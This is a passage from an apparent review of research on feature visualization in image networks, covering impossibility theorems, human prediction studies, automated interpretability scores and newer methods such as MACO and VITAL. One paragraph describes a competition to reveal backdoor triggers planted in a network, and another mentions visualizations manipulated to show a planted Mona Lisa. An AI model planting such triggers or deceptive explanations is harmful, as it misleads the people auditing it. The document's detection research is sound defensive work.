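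The table also shows that the check relies on a small difference, only about 0.1, between same-class and different-class photographs. Tagade and Rumbelow found that the raw values stay close together through most of the network and separate sharply only near the end. The original GoogLeNet result probably rests on similarly small differences in the early layers, so a score of 0 there is weaker evidence against the visualizations than it seems. The low scores in the middle of the network are more serious.

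Tagade and Rumbelow then tested whether prototypes lead to correct predictions about photographs. ResNet-18's prototype for "academic gown" had a prominent light-skinned face, so they predicted lower accuracy on darker-skinned people in gowns. Accuracy was 60% for darker-skinned people and 72.5% for lighter-skinned people, but with about 50 photographs in each group, a gap of that size could easily be chance. The prototype for "mortarboard" had a much weaker face, which suggested that the network would mistake mortarboards for gowns when a face was visible. Its accuracy on mortarboards was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one. The results are encouraging for prototypes, but Tagade and Rumbelow did not try the same predictions with standard visualizations, so the results don't show that higher similarity scores made the predictions more accurate.

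*Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports a similar result using Pearson correlation. Its method starts the search from a photograph and penalizes changes to the activations in an intermediate layer. On average, its images for a class produce activations that correlate more strongly with those of real photographs than the photographs' activations correlate with each other. This is not true of conventional visualizations. Without the penalty, the images become more like conventional visualizations even though the search starts from a photograph. However, the penalty directly optimizes for something close to what the correlation measures.

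There seem to be no 2025 or 2026 scores for this check on other networks. The check would be awkward to apply to VITAL, because VITAL optimizes an image until its intermediate activations have the same distribution as those of photographs. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (Gustav, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether experts can read visualizations consistently. It showed four pathologists real tissue images and visualizations from a vision transformer, and compared how well they agreed on the type of tissue. Agreement fell from 0.75 on the real images to 0.31 on the visualizations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Experts could read a visualization consistently even if the network's activations on it didn't match those on photographs.

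A visualization can pass the check, by activating the network much as photographs do, and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every cow stands on grass. If a unit responds to the grass and not the cow, but its visualization shows a realistic cow on grass, the visualization would pass and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. Top-activating photographs pass automatically and leave the same ambiguity.

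A picture may also leave out something important. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes a contest to reveal triggers planted in a network, such as a small patch that makes it report the wrong class. Tagade and Rumbelow, who entered a version of their prototype method, found that maximizing the class score tended to hide the triggers behind stronger features that the network had learned from ordinary photographs. They had to change the objective to reveal the triggers.

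## What a maximum can prove about a unit

The prototypes of Tagade and Rumbelow suggest that better methods can fix some faults of standard visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues studied the limits of such fixes by supposing that a viewer receives the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest possible activations. They proved that, unless the viewer already knows a lot about the unit, these two images can't guarantee a better prediction of its activation on other images than a guess halfway between the two extremes.

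### The prediction problem

In the theorems, an image is a list of *d* numbers between 0 and 1, where *d* would be 150,528 for GoogLeNet. The activation *f(x)* also lies between 0 and 1. The viewer receives four things:

Φ(*f*) = (*x*min, *x*max, *f*min, *f*max)

For a unit *f*, the viewer receives Φ(*f*), which consists of the image with the lowest activation, the image with the highest, and the two activations themselves. The viewer uses a rule *D* to predict the unit's activation for every image from this information. *D* can be a formula, another network or a person's judgment. The error, ‖*f* − *D*(Φ(*f*))‖∞, is the largest gap between predicted and actual activation over all images.

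Proposition 1 supplies the baseline. There is a rule *D* such that, for every *f*,

‖*f* − *D*(Φ(*f*))‖∞ ≤ (*f*max − *f*min) / 2

This rule ignores both pictures and predicts the midpoint of the unit's activation range for every image. If the activations run from 0.2 to 0.8, the rule always predicts 0.5 and is never off by more than 0.3.

According to Theorem 1, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. It covers several classes of function, including all neural networks. Take any rule *D* and any unit *f* in one of these classes. The class then contains a unit *f′* with

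Φ(*f′*) = Φ(*f*) and ‖*f′* − *D*(Φ(*f′*))‖∞ ≥ (*f′*max − *f′*min) / 2

The proof needs only two functions with the same extremes. Imagine an image with a single pixel, *x*. Function A stays at 0 until *x* = 0.5 and then climbs in a straight line to 1 at *x* = 1. Function B climbs in a straight line from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 0.5 and stays there. Both have a minimum of 0 at *x* = 0 and a maximum of 1 at *x* = 1, so the viewer receives the same four things for both. But at *x* = 0.5, A outputs 0 and B outputs 1. Whatever the rule predicts there, it is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. (The flat stretches mean that A's minimum and B's maximum are ties. Tilting those stretches very slightly removes the ties and hardly changes the error.)

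Theorem 2 asks less of the viewer, who now only has to decide whether an activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Let *m* be the midpoint, and let 1[...] equal 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For any rule and any unit that isn't constant, some unit *f′* in the same class has the same Φ and

‖1[*f′* > *m*] − 1[*D*(Φ(*f′*)) > *m*]‖∞ = 1

In words, the rule puts at least one image on the wrong side of the midpoint. A and B prove this too, because at *x* = 0.5 they lie on opposite sides. (The paper prints a different norm in this formula, but its proof uses the largest difference over all images.)

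Both theorems allow a viewer to be right about some units. A rule that always answered "function A" would be correct whenever the unit computed A. But the same pictures also fit units for which the rule is wrong, and the viewer can't tell from the pictures which kind of unit they have. The theorems are therefore consistent with people predicting activations from visualizations better than chance.

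### What it helps to know about the unit

A viewer who knows something about *f* in advance can rule out some of the alternatives. Geirhos and colleagues went through a series of assumptions, most of which turned out not to help:

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can the extremes predict its activation, exactly or approximately? | Can they show which extreme it is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
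| Nothing (a black box) | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a trained neural network | No | No |
| It is Lipschitz, with a known constant *L* | No | Only for small *L* |
| It is piecewise affine (made of straight pieces) | No | No |
| It is monotonic (raising pixel values never lowers it, or never raises it) | No | No |
| It is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
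| It is affine (a constant plus a weighted sum), with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Functions A and B account for much of the table. Both are piecewise linear and never decrease, and a sufficiently large network can compute either one exactly.

The row for trained networks adds no information about networks trained on photographs, because Geirhos and colleagues count a network as trained if it minimizes the average loss on some distribution of labelled data, and they allow any distribution. One can always invent data whose average label for each image equals the network's output, so every network with outputs between 0 and 1 counts as trained.

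If a unit has Lipschitz constant *L*, its activation changes by at most *L* times the largest change in any pixel value. A and B each climb the whole activation range in half the distance between the extreme images, so they are possible if *L* is at least twice the slope of a direct climb. For activations from 0 to 1, and extreme images that differ completely in at least one pixel, *L* must be at least 2. Adversarial examples suggest that *L* is far higher for ordinary units. If changing every pixel value by 4/255 can move an activation by half its range, *L* is at least about 32.

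For convex functions, the paper proves that some error of at least a quarter of the range is unavoidable. It leaves open whether a viewer could get below a half, but a simple example shows that the viewer can't. The straight line *f(x)* = *x* and a function that stays at 0 until *x* = 0.9 and then climbs to 1 are both convex and have the same extremes. At *x* = 0.9 they differ by 0.9, so any guess is off by at least 0.45 for one of them. Moving the bend closer to 1 brings this error as close to a half as one likes.

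### An example with two pixels

The most surprising "no" in the table is for affine functions, which are about as simple as functions of an image can be. Take an image with two pixels and the unit

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *a*·*x*₂ + (1 − *a*)(1 − *x*₁)

where *a* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The activation rises as the first pixel gets darker and as the second gets brighter. Whatever *a* is, the minimum is 0 at (1, 0) and the maximum is 1 at (0, 1). The "feature visualization" is always a black pixel next to a white one.

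| Image (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Activation if *a* = 0.99 | Activation if *a* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the minimum | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1), the maximum | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| (0, 0) | 0.01 | 0.99 |

One unit responds almost only to the second pixel and the other almost only to the first. They agree everywhere on the line between the extremes and disagree almost completely at the other two corners. The search produces the same picture for both because it pushes each pixel to its limit, however little that pixel affects the unit.

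This qualifies the argument of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert that grass appears in an optimized image only if it raised the activation. Even if so, the grass could have raised it by 1% or by 99%. The problem gets worse with more pixels. If an affine unit gives every pixel a nonzero weight, the images that maximize and minimize its activation show whether each weight is positive or negative, and the two activations give the total size of the weights, but not how that total is divided among the pixels.

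(The paper's proof treats the unit as fully recoverable whenever the minimum is at (0, 0). That fails if the maximum is at (1, 1), since *a*·*x*₁ + (1 − *a*)·*x*₂ has the same ambiguity. The theorem itself still holds, but it covers fewer cases than it could.)

Part of the ambiguity comes from the limits on pixel values. If the search fixes the norm of the image, as Erhan and colleagues originally proposed, and lets pixel values go beyond 0 and 1, the best image is proportional to the weights. For *a* = 0.99, the second value would be −99 times the first, and a viewer could calculate *a* from the image. Geirhos and colleagues note that a regularization penalty might also make this possible with pixel values kept between 0 and 1. The penalties that researchers add to make visualizations look natural could therefore also make them more informative, at least for affine units.

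### Do trained networks avoid the bad cases?

The theorems describe the worst-case unit that fits the pictures and the worst-case image for that unit. Training may rarely produce such units, and such images may be rare among photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples for units are very simple functions, each of which extends easily to a whole family, so their argument doesn't rely on contorted functions that ordinary training would never learn. They concede that the training data might still make the counterexamples more or less likely. Finding out would require knowing which functions training on realistic data tends to produce, which would mean resolving some very large open problems in learning theory. They leave extending the negative results to account for the training procedure as an open problem.

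The reply answers the objection that the counterexamples are contrived, but it doesn't show that they are common. A function that increases steadily from its minimum to its maximum is just as simple as A or B, and training might be more likely to produce it.

A rule can fail on more than one unusual image. Averaged over all values of *x*, A and B differ by half their range, so any rule has an average error of at least a quarter of the range for at least one of them. But this average is over all possible images, nearly all of which look like static. The theorems don't cover the average error over photographs, which is what most users of the method care about.

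The evidence from trained units is mixed. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, studied 60 units in each of six layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each unit, they found an image at a peak of its activation. They then chose a lower activation and searched for the images producing it that looked most and least like the peak image. A trained generator produced all the images.

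In the later layers, activation fell off at a fairly similar rate in every direction from the peak. Near the end of the network, among images with the same activation, the one most different from the peak image was on average only 1.77 times as far from it as the most similar one. A worst-case function could vary much more with direction. A viewer who knew the width of such a peak could therefore predict activations near it. However, searches that started from random images found images much farther from the peak than searches that started at the peak. Wang and Ponce concluded that the units have several separate peaks, which are most isolated in the higher layers. A picture of one peak therefore doesn't show whether the unit has others.

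*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a unit in the last block of an ordinary ResNet-50, unit 136, that responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Even a perfect picture of the unit's maximum would give a viewer no reason to expect its response to dog-like animals. Training on photographs can therefore produce such a unit, though we can't tell from one example how common they are.

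### From extremes to random samples

The argument also applies to top-activating images. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave very differently, even near those peaks. The ten highest activations in a dataset of 50,000 photographs only set an upper bound on the other 49,990.

Those other photographs matter to the network. Oikarinen and Weng set each unit of ResNet-50 to zero and measured how much the network's predictions changed on each photograph. They then added up the changes, starting from the photographs that activated the unit most:

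| Photographs included | Average share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.258% |
| Top 100 | 1.522% |
| Top 10% | 31.42% |
| Top 50% | 77.46% |

A label based on a unit's top 15 images, such as MILAN's, can fit all of them and still give no information about the photographs that account for more than 99% of the unit's effect.

The impossibility argument weakens as a researcher records activations across the whole range, because each recorded activation rules out the functions that are inconsistent with it. No finite number of photographs determines the activation on every possible image without an assumption about how the function behaves between them. But a random sample can be enough to describe the unit's behavior on photographs in general.

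Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a guarantee of this kind for concept labels. They treat labelling a unit as machine learning in reverse, a search for a concept that matches a unit rather than a network that matches a human concept. The standard theory of learning from samples therefore applies to labelling as well as training.

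Suppose that a researcher draws *n* photographs at random and scores every concept on a list of |*C*| concepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every measured score is within *r* of the score that the concept would get on the whole population of photographs. If the score is accuracy, meaning how often the unit is on when the concept is present and off when it is absent, then

*r* = √( log(2|*C*|/δ) / (2*n*) )

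With 10,000 photographs, the 1,197 concepts in Broden and δ = 0.05, *r* is about 0.023. Four times as many photographs would halve *r*. The true score of the concept with the highest measured score is at most 2*r* below that of the best concept on the list.

The guarantee is looser for IoU, because *n* counts only photographs where the unit is active or the concept is present. With 500 such photographs, *r* is about 0.10. That is more than twice network dissection's cut-off of 0.04, although the cut-off applies to regions within images and this calculation uses whole images.

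The theorem guarantees a reliable measurement of how well a label fits a unit, not that the label fits well. If even the best concept on the list fits poorly, a large random sample will show this. The theorem doesn't cover scores computed only on top-activating images, because those images are chosen for their high activation rather than at random. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) makes a related point about the common practice of asking people whether a label describes those images. The resulting score doesn't reflect whether the concept also appears in images that don't activate the unit strongly.

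Yan and colleagues also propose giving each unit a set of candidate labels. They resample the photographs 100 times, label the unit each time, and add labels to the set, most frequent first, until they account for 95 of the 100 runs. They derive a probability that the set contains the right concept, assuming that this concept is on the list and beats all others by a clear margin. The proof also assumes that the runs are independent, but they all draw on the same photographs. An unrepresentative collection would skew every run, so the stated probability may be too high.

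Other interpretability methods share the underlying problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes it as non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the same observations equally well. It proposes restricting the explanations under consideration and running more informative tests on the network, such as targeted interventions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, found the same problem in attribution methods. A broad family of these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behavior, whereas running the model many times on relevant inputs can do better. The equivalent for a unit is to record its activation on the photographs one wants to know about.

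Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures the complexity of a function by the length of the shortest program that computes it. If an explanation has a much shorter program than the model, the two must differ on some input, because otherwise that program would also compute the model. A short label therefore can't be exactly right on every image, however a researcher arrives at it, but it could still be nearly right on almost all photographs.

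Three other recent papers give guarantees, but none bounds the error of a prediction made from a feature visualization. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best-scoring combination of concepts in its search space. The method in *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset used to find it. For language models, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) bounds how far an interpretable stand-in for part of a network can differ from the original.

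### Are more linear units easier to interpret?

Geirhos and colleagues see two ways forward: giving up on maximizing activations, or building networks that let us assume much more about them. As a first test of the second idea, they examined whether units that behave more linearly are easier for people to interpret.

The researchers used 84 GoogLeNet units from an earlier experiment, which had measured how well people could use visualizations to tell strongly activating photographs from weakly activating ones. For each unit, they started a visualization search from each of its 20 top-activating photographs, ran it for 512 steps, and recorded the angle between the gradients at consecutive steps. An affine function has the same gradient everywhere, so its angles would all be zero.

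Units with smaller angles at the very start of the search tended to have higher interpretability scores (Spearman correlation −0.36, *p* = 0.001). Including later steps weakened this correlation. A more global measure, the distance between the search's path and a straight line from the starting photograph to the final image, showed no relation to interpretability (0.02, *p* = 0.86).

Geirhos and colleagues call this very preliminary evidence. The correlation is modest, and it is the best result from many path lengths and two measures. It also isn't quite a test of the theorems, because an affine unit with many inputs is still marked "no" in their table. The early angles measure whether a unit behaves regularly near photographs that already activate it strongly. That could well help people judge other strongly activating photographs, but not the rest of the unit's range.

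A more direct approach is to choose an architecture whose weights people can analyze. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) studies layers that multiply together two weighted sums of their inputs, with no other nonlinear step. Standard linear algebra can break such a layer's weights into patterns, and in image classifiers some of these patterns were interpretable. The weights specify the layer's function everywhere, so researchers don't need to infer it from its maximum. The paper reports that these layers perform competitively with standard ones.

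## How well people predict activations from visualizations

The impossibility theorems are about the worst unit that fits a given picture. They leave open how much a picture helps people with the units that training actually produces. Researchers have measured this by showing people visualizations of a unit and asking them to predict its response to new photographs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a simple measure of how much an explanation helps:

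utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

The second term is there because people can sometimes guess well without an explanation. A tougher test for feature visualizations is to compare them with top-activating photographs, which are much easier to obtain.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues ran the first such experiments on units in the middle of a network, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. On each trial, a participant saw two photographs, called query images, and had to pick the one that activated a GoogLeNet unit more strongly. ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs were ranked by how strongly they activated the unit, and one query image came from roughly the top hundred and the other from roughly the bottom hundred.

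To help participants choose, nine reference images on one side of the screen showed what activates the unit most, and nine on the other side showed what activates it least. The references were either visualizations made with the 2017 recipe or other photographs from these two extremes. A control condition had no references. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 3 with every answer and then learned whether they were right.

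The first experiment tested ten people who knew convolutional networks on 45 units. Participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with visualizations, but did little better than the 50% expected from guessing when they had no references. This improvement of about 30 percentage points is good evidence that visualizations contain information about how units respond to photographs. However, participants chose correctly in 92% of trials when their references were photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. They were also highly confident much more often with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

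A second experiment tested 80 units on 23 people, 13 of whom had no background in the field. It also varied the number of references. In 2021 the same group repeated the basic comparison online, with 130 crowdworkers for each type of reference. The ranges are two standard errors:

| Experiment | Correct with photographs | Correct with visualizations |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 9 strong and 9 weak references | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% |
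| Second experiment, 9 strong and 9 weak references | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |
| Second experiment, 1 strong reference only | 73 ± 4% | 64 ± 5% |
| Online repetition, 9 strong and 9 weak references | 84 ± 3% | 65 ± 3% |

(For the single reference, the paper's abstract gives 65% and its results section 64%, presumably because of rounding.)

The widely quoted 82% is the best score people achieved with visualizations, and scores in the later experiments were well below it. Practice may be part of the reason, since people in the first experiment did 45 main trials with each type of reference and the crowdworkers did nine. The first experiment also included nine units picked because they looked easy to interpret. Scores with photographs held up better, so the gap between the two methods grew from 10 points to 19.

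Expertise made no significant difference in the second experiment. The hand-picked units were slightly easier than random ones, but for visualizations alone the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.18). This is some evidence against the common suspicion that published visualizations look convincing only because researchers choose the best ones. But with only nine hand-picked units and ten people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

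Some of the success came from the weakly activating references. Several participants reported solving trials by elimination, choosing the other photograph when one clearly matched the weak references. Readers can't use this strategy with the many published visualizations that show only what activates a unit.

For a few units, the two kinds of reference gave very different results. Only four of the ten participants chose correctly from the visualizations of one unit in mixed4d, but nine did so from its photographs. For a unit in mixed5b, participants did better with the visualizations. Ten answers per unit is very little data, but the pattern fits the advice in *Zoom In* to look at both. Borowski and colleagues also admit that they were often surprised when participants found the right photograph, and couldn't explain how they had done it.

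One could object that photographs have an unfair advantage as references because the query images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the point of explaining a unit is to understand how it behaves on natural images. They add that optimized images were supposed to benefit from not having to look natural, since this lets them isolate what the unit responds to. Any such benefit was too small to make up for the unfamiliar look. (The network's unlike processing of visualizations and photographs may also have contributed.)

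### Predicting what happens when part of a photograph is covered

People can do the two-photograph task without knowing what causes a unit to activate. If a unit's top-activating photographs all show dogs on grass, a viewer can correctly pick the query image with a dog on grass without knowing whether the unit responds to the dog or the grass. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that visualizations separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely appears alongside it. Testing that claim requires an intervention, such as hiding the dog.

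Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested how well people predict activations from visualizations in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took photographs that strongly activate a GoogLeNet unit and covered part of each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels. For each photograph, they found the square positions that left the activation highest and lowest. Participants saw both versions and chose the one that activated the unit more. For a unit that detects dogs' heads, the right answer would be the version in which the head is still visible.

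The study recruited 323 crowdworkers and used the data of 50 people in each of five conditions, after excluding those who failed its attention checks. Each person worked through 18 units. What they saw as references depended on the condition:

- nine visualizations
- nine top-activating photographs
- five photographs and four visualizations
- nine photographs, blurred except for the patch that activates the unit most
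- nothing

People chose correctly in 60% of trials with no references and in 67% with visualizations. The abstract gives the second figure as 68%, which again looks like rounding. With the three other kinds of reference, people scored between 66% and 67%. They did significantly better with any of the four kinds than with none, but there were no significant differences between the kinds. The paper's two first authors, who had designed the task, also took it and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers.

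On this task, the utility of a visualization is 7 or 8 points, far below the 30 in the first experiment, and ordinary photographs are just as useful. Each score is uncertain by 3 to 5 points, so either kind of image could have a small advantage. But if photographs confused viewers about causes, as the argument for optimization implies, they should have done clearly worse than visualizations.

People did better than chance without references because the covered photographs themselves contain clues. For example, a square over blank sky probably affects a unit's activation less than a square over an animal. Zimmermann and colleagues tested two rules based on such clues. Always choosing the version whose hidden pixels varied least was right in 63% of trials. The other rule chose the version that hid less of the main object, as marked by three of the researchers. It scored 63% when they averaged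 their separate results and 70% when they took a majority vote. A rule that uses no information about the unit therefore did about as well as people who had nine visualizations of it.

The task's square covers about 16% of the image, so it can hide a whole head but may be too coarse to separate an eye from a face. In some trials the two versions of the image activated the unit almost equally, and accuracy tended to be higher when the activations differed more. Participants found a few units easy in every condition, but on most they were close to chance or just above it. Because no explanation helps much on many of the trials, the task can miss real differences between explanations.

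### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Both experiments used GoogLeNet, the network for which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had tuned their visualization method. Larger networks might be easier to interpret, since having more units reduces the need to represent several features with one unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with the two-photograph task on nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two of the nine were trained on 400 million images instead of about a million, and one was trained adversarially.

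In the experiment, more than 1,900 crowdworkers judged 767 units, with about 30 people per unit in each condition. To treat the networks fairly, the researchers used a procedure that adapted the visualization settings to each unit instead of keeping them fixed. They made no visualizations for the two vision transformers because the one published method they considered added so much noise that it amounted to a random search, and without the noise the images were unintelligible.

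No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs as references, scores were around 80% for all nine networks, and most differences between them were not significant. The study was designed to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so it could have missed smaller ones. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Scores were higher with photographs than with visualizations for every network tested with both. Adversarial training made the visualizations of ResNet-50 substantially more useful, as earlier work had suggested, but they were still much less useful than photographs.

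In all the experiments so far, the two query photographs came from the very ends of the unit's activation range, which makes the choice as easy as possible. The results were more worrying when Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the task for two versions of ResNet-50 with less extreme query photographs and the same references. When the strong query image came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, accuracy fell almost to chance with visualizations as references and dropped sharply with photographs as references. Accuracy with photographs fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The researchers did not test visualizations at those percentiles because the scores were already so low.

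A photograph at the 99th percentile is still extreme because it activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do, although in a training set of over a million images, more than 10,000 activate the unit even more strongly. Most ordinary photographs produce activations well below this level, so the scores of 65% to 82% are little evidence of how well visualizations help people predict a network's response to them.

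The researchers considered whether the harder task was unfair. If a unit had one group of very strong activations and a separate group of weaker ones, the references and the query images might show different behavior. They looked at the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, so they expected each unit to behave similarly across the range. But a smooth distribution can still contain several kinds of image. ResNet-50's unit 136, for example, responds most strongly to snow and less strongly to dog-like animals. If many units are like that, the harder task is still a fair test of the explanation, because the explanation shows people only what activates the unit most strongly.

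Accuracy fell for almost all units as the query images became less extreme, but the size of the drop was not strongly related to a unit's score on the easy task. Researchers therefore can't use the easy task to identify units whose whole behavior people understand.

### An automated judge

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that makes the same choice between two query images. The program uses DreamSim, a model trained to rate how similar two images look to people.

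Let *E*₊ and *E*₋ be the strongly and weakly activating references, *q*₊ and *q*₋ the two query images, and *s(q, E)* the average similarity between a query image and a set of references. The program computes

*d*₊ = *s*(*q*₊, *E*₊) − *s*(*q*₊, *E*₋)

*d*₋ = *s*(*q*₋, *E*₊) − *s*(*q*₋, *E*₋)

*p* = σ(α(*d*₊ − *d*₋))

The first line measures how much more the strong query image resembles the strong references than the weak ones. The second line does the same for the weak query image. The function σ turns the difference between the two into a probability of choosing correctly. A difference of zero gives 0.5, and α sets how quickly the probability moves away from 0.5 as the difference grows. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of *p* over 20 pairs of query images.

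Suppose, for illustration, that the strong query image has a similarity of 0.50 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, so *d*₊ = 0.20. If the weak query image has similarities of 0.35 to the strong references and 0.45 to the weak ones, then *d*₋ = −0.10, and the difference *d*₊ − *d*₋ is 0.30. The paper gives α as 0.16, but multiplying the difference by 0.16 could never produce a probability above about 0.66, and the paper reports scores of 0.99. Presumably the program divides by 0.16 instead, which would make *p* about 0.87.

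The researchers set α using 5% of the units that people had already judged, then compared the program's scores with the human scores. The correlation was 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across individual units. Human scores are noisy because each rests on about 30 answers, and the researchers estimated that even an ideal program would reach a correlation of only about 0.82 across units. Two older similarity models gave lower correlations across units, about 0.5 and 0.7.

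The program also predicted results in advance. It picked the 42 easiest and the 42 hardest untested units in each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and 236 new participants then judged them. People did best on the units rated easiest, worse on random units and worst on those rated hardest. This supports the program's ratings much more strongly than a correlation with old data does.

The program then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as references. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. The human study of nine networks had found no clear relationship for photographs, perhaps because nine networks were too few to show it. Units in wider layers tended to score higher, which fits the idea that features have to share units when there are too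 few of them.

The DreamSim-based score predicts human performance almost as well as the noise in the data allows, but what it measures is less clear. DreamSim only compares how images look, with no access to the unit or to a description of what it detects. People may solve the task in much the same way, by matching appearances, without forming any correct idea of what the unit responds to.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also tracked the scores of units in a ResNet-50 during training. The units scored above chance even before training, when the weights were random. The top-activating images suggested that these units depended heavily on color, which is easy to match by eye. The average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colors and shapes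 and later replaces them with more complex ones. A high score can therefore mean that a unit detects something simple, and it doesn't show that the unit matters to the network.

The program also works with visualizations as references, at least for ranking networks. Its averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ones. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) computes how clear the common theme of a unit's example images is and whether they show several distinct themes, then checks both measures against people's judgments. Neither program removes the main weakness of the human experiments, because a measure that agrees with people on extreme images may not apply to the rest of a unit's range.

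### Do better-looking visualizations help?

All the visualizations in these experiments came from versions of the 2017 method, so a better method might close the gap with photographs. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) introduced MACO in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* to make feature visualization work on newer networks. They had noticed that the 2017 method's images for a vision transformer contained far more fine detail than photographs do.

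The older method adjusts both the strength and the position of each Fourier wave. MACO fixes each strength at its average over the photographs in ImageNet and adjusts only the positions, so the search cannot strengthen the waves that carry fine detail. This choice follows experiments on human vision, which found that people recognize objects mainly from the positions of the waves. Fixing the strengths halves the number of values to adjust and removes the penalty weight λ, which a researcher would otherwise have to choose. MACO still crops the image and adds noise during the search, and it can fade out areas that had little influence on the activation.

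Fel and colleagues tested whether this helps people by giving 174 participants the task with the covered photographs for VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. One group saw the old visualizations, one saw MACO's images with the fading, one saw them without it, and a control group saw no visualizations. Both MACO groups were significantly more likely to choose correctly than the group with the old visualizations, which did not do significantly better than the control group. Overall, participants found the vision transformer harder than the other two networks.

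This study is the best evidence that changing how visualizations are made can make them more useful. But it had no group that saw photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO visualizations help as much as photographs do. It also tested only units in the output layer, where each unit stands for a class such as "white shark". A participant who recognizes a shark in the visualization can choose the version of the photograph in which the shark is visible, but so could someone who had only read the word "shark". More realistic images might help less in the middle of a network, where no one knows in advance what a unit detects.

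In tests on another transformer, MACO's cropping and noise made its images more similar to photographs, as measured by a network, but reduced how strongly they activated the class scores by more than half. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that realistic images don't necessarily explain a network well. If a network relies on an odd pattern that rarely occurs in photographs, an accurate picture of that pattern may have to look unnatural.

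VITAL (Görgün and colleagues, 2025) moves further toward photographs by matching the activations they produce instead of maximizing an activation. The reference photographs are random pictures of the class when visualizing a class score, or the top-activating patches when visualizing a unit inside the network. The method records how strongly each channel in certain layers responds across these images and sorts the values. It does the same for the generated image, then adjusts that image until the two sorted lists match. A pattern that repeats all over the image would produce too many high values, so the method discourages it.

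Matching photographs can reintroduce features that merely co-occur with what a unit detects, a problem that optimization was meant to solve. If birds usually appear on grass, the reference images for a beak detector will activate grass channels, and the generated image will tend to include grass. For units inside the network, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit under study. A channel that responds to grass but contributes nothing to the beak detector then has no influence on the image. The quality of the result depends on the attribution method that produces these estimates.

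Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with the 2017 method, MACO and another synthesis method, and report that VITAL's images were easier to understand, including in a user study. VITAL builds its images from top-activating photographs, so the most informative comparison would be with those photographs, since the synthetic images may add nothing for a viewer who can see them.

In 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested their method, which samples images from a diffusion model, on 100 randomly chosen outputs of a sparse autoencoder. Four people and two AI models saw sets of four images without knowing which method had made them, described the shared theme, and rated its clarity from 1 to 4. Both the people and the AI models gave the new method higher ratings than MACO and another method, DiffExplainer.

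That pilot was small, and it measured the clarity of the images rather than their accuracy. Participants didn't have to predict activations, so a clear but wrong image would have scored just as well. The Mona Lisa that Geirhos and colleagues planted in GoogLeNet's visualizations would presumably have scored well too. Diffusion models are especially good at producing clear images, so a prediction test is even more necessary for methods that use them.

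### Why the theorems allow these results

The above-chance scores are consistent with the theorems, which rule out a guarantee for every unit but allow success with some. The participants' task is also easier because they compare two images, whereas the theorems concern predictions for a single image.

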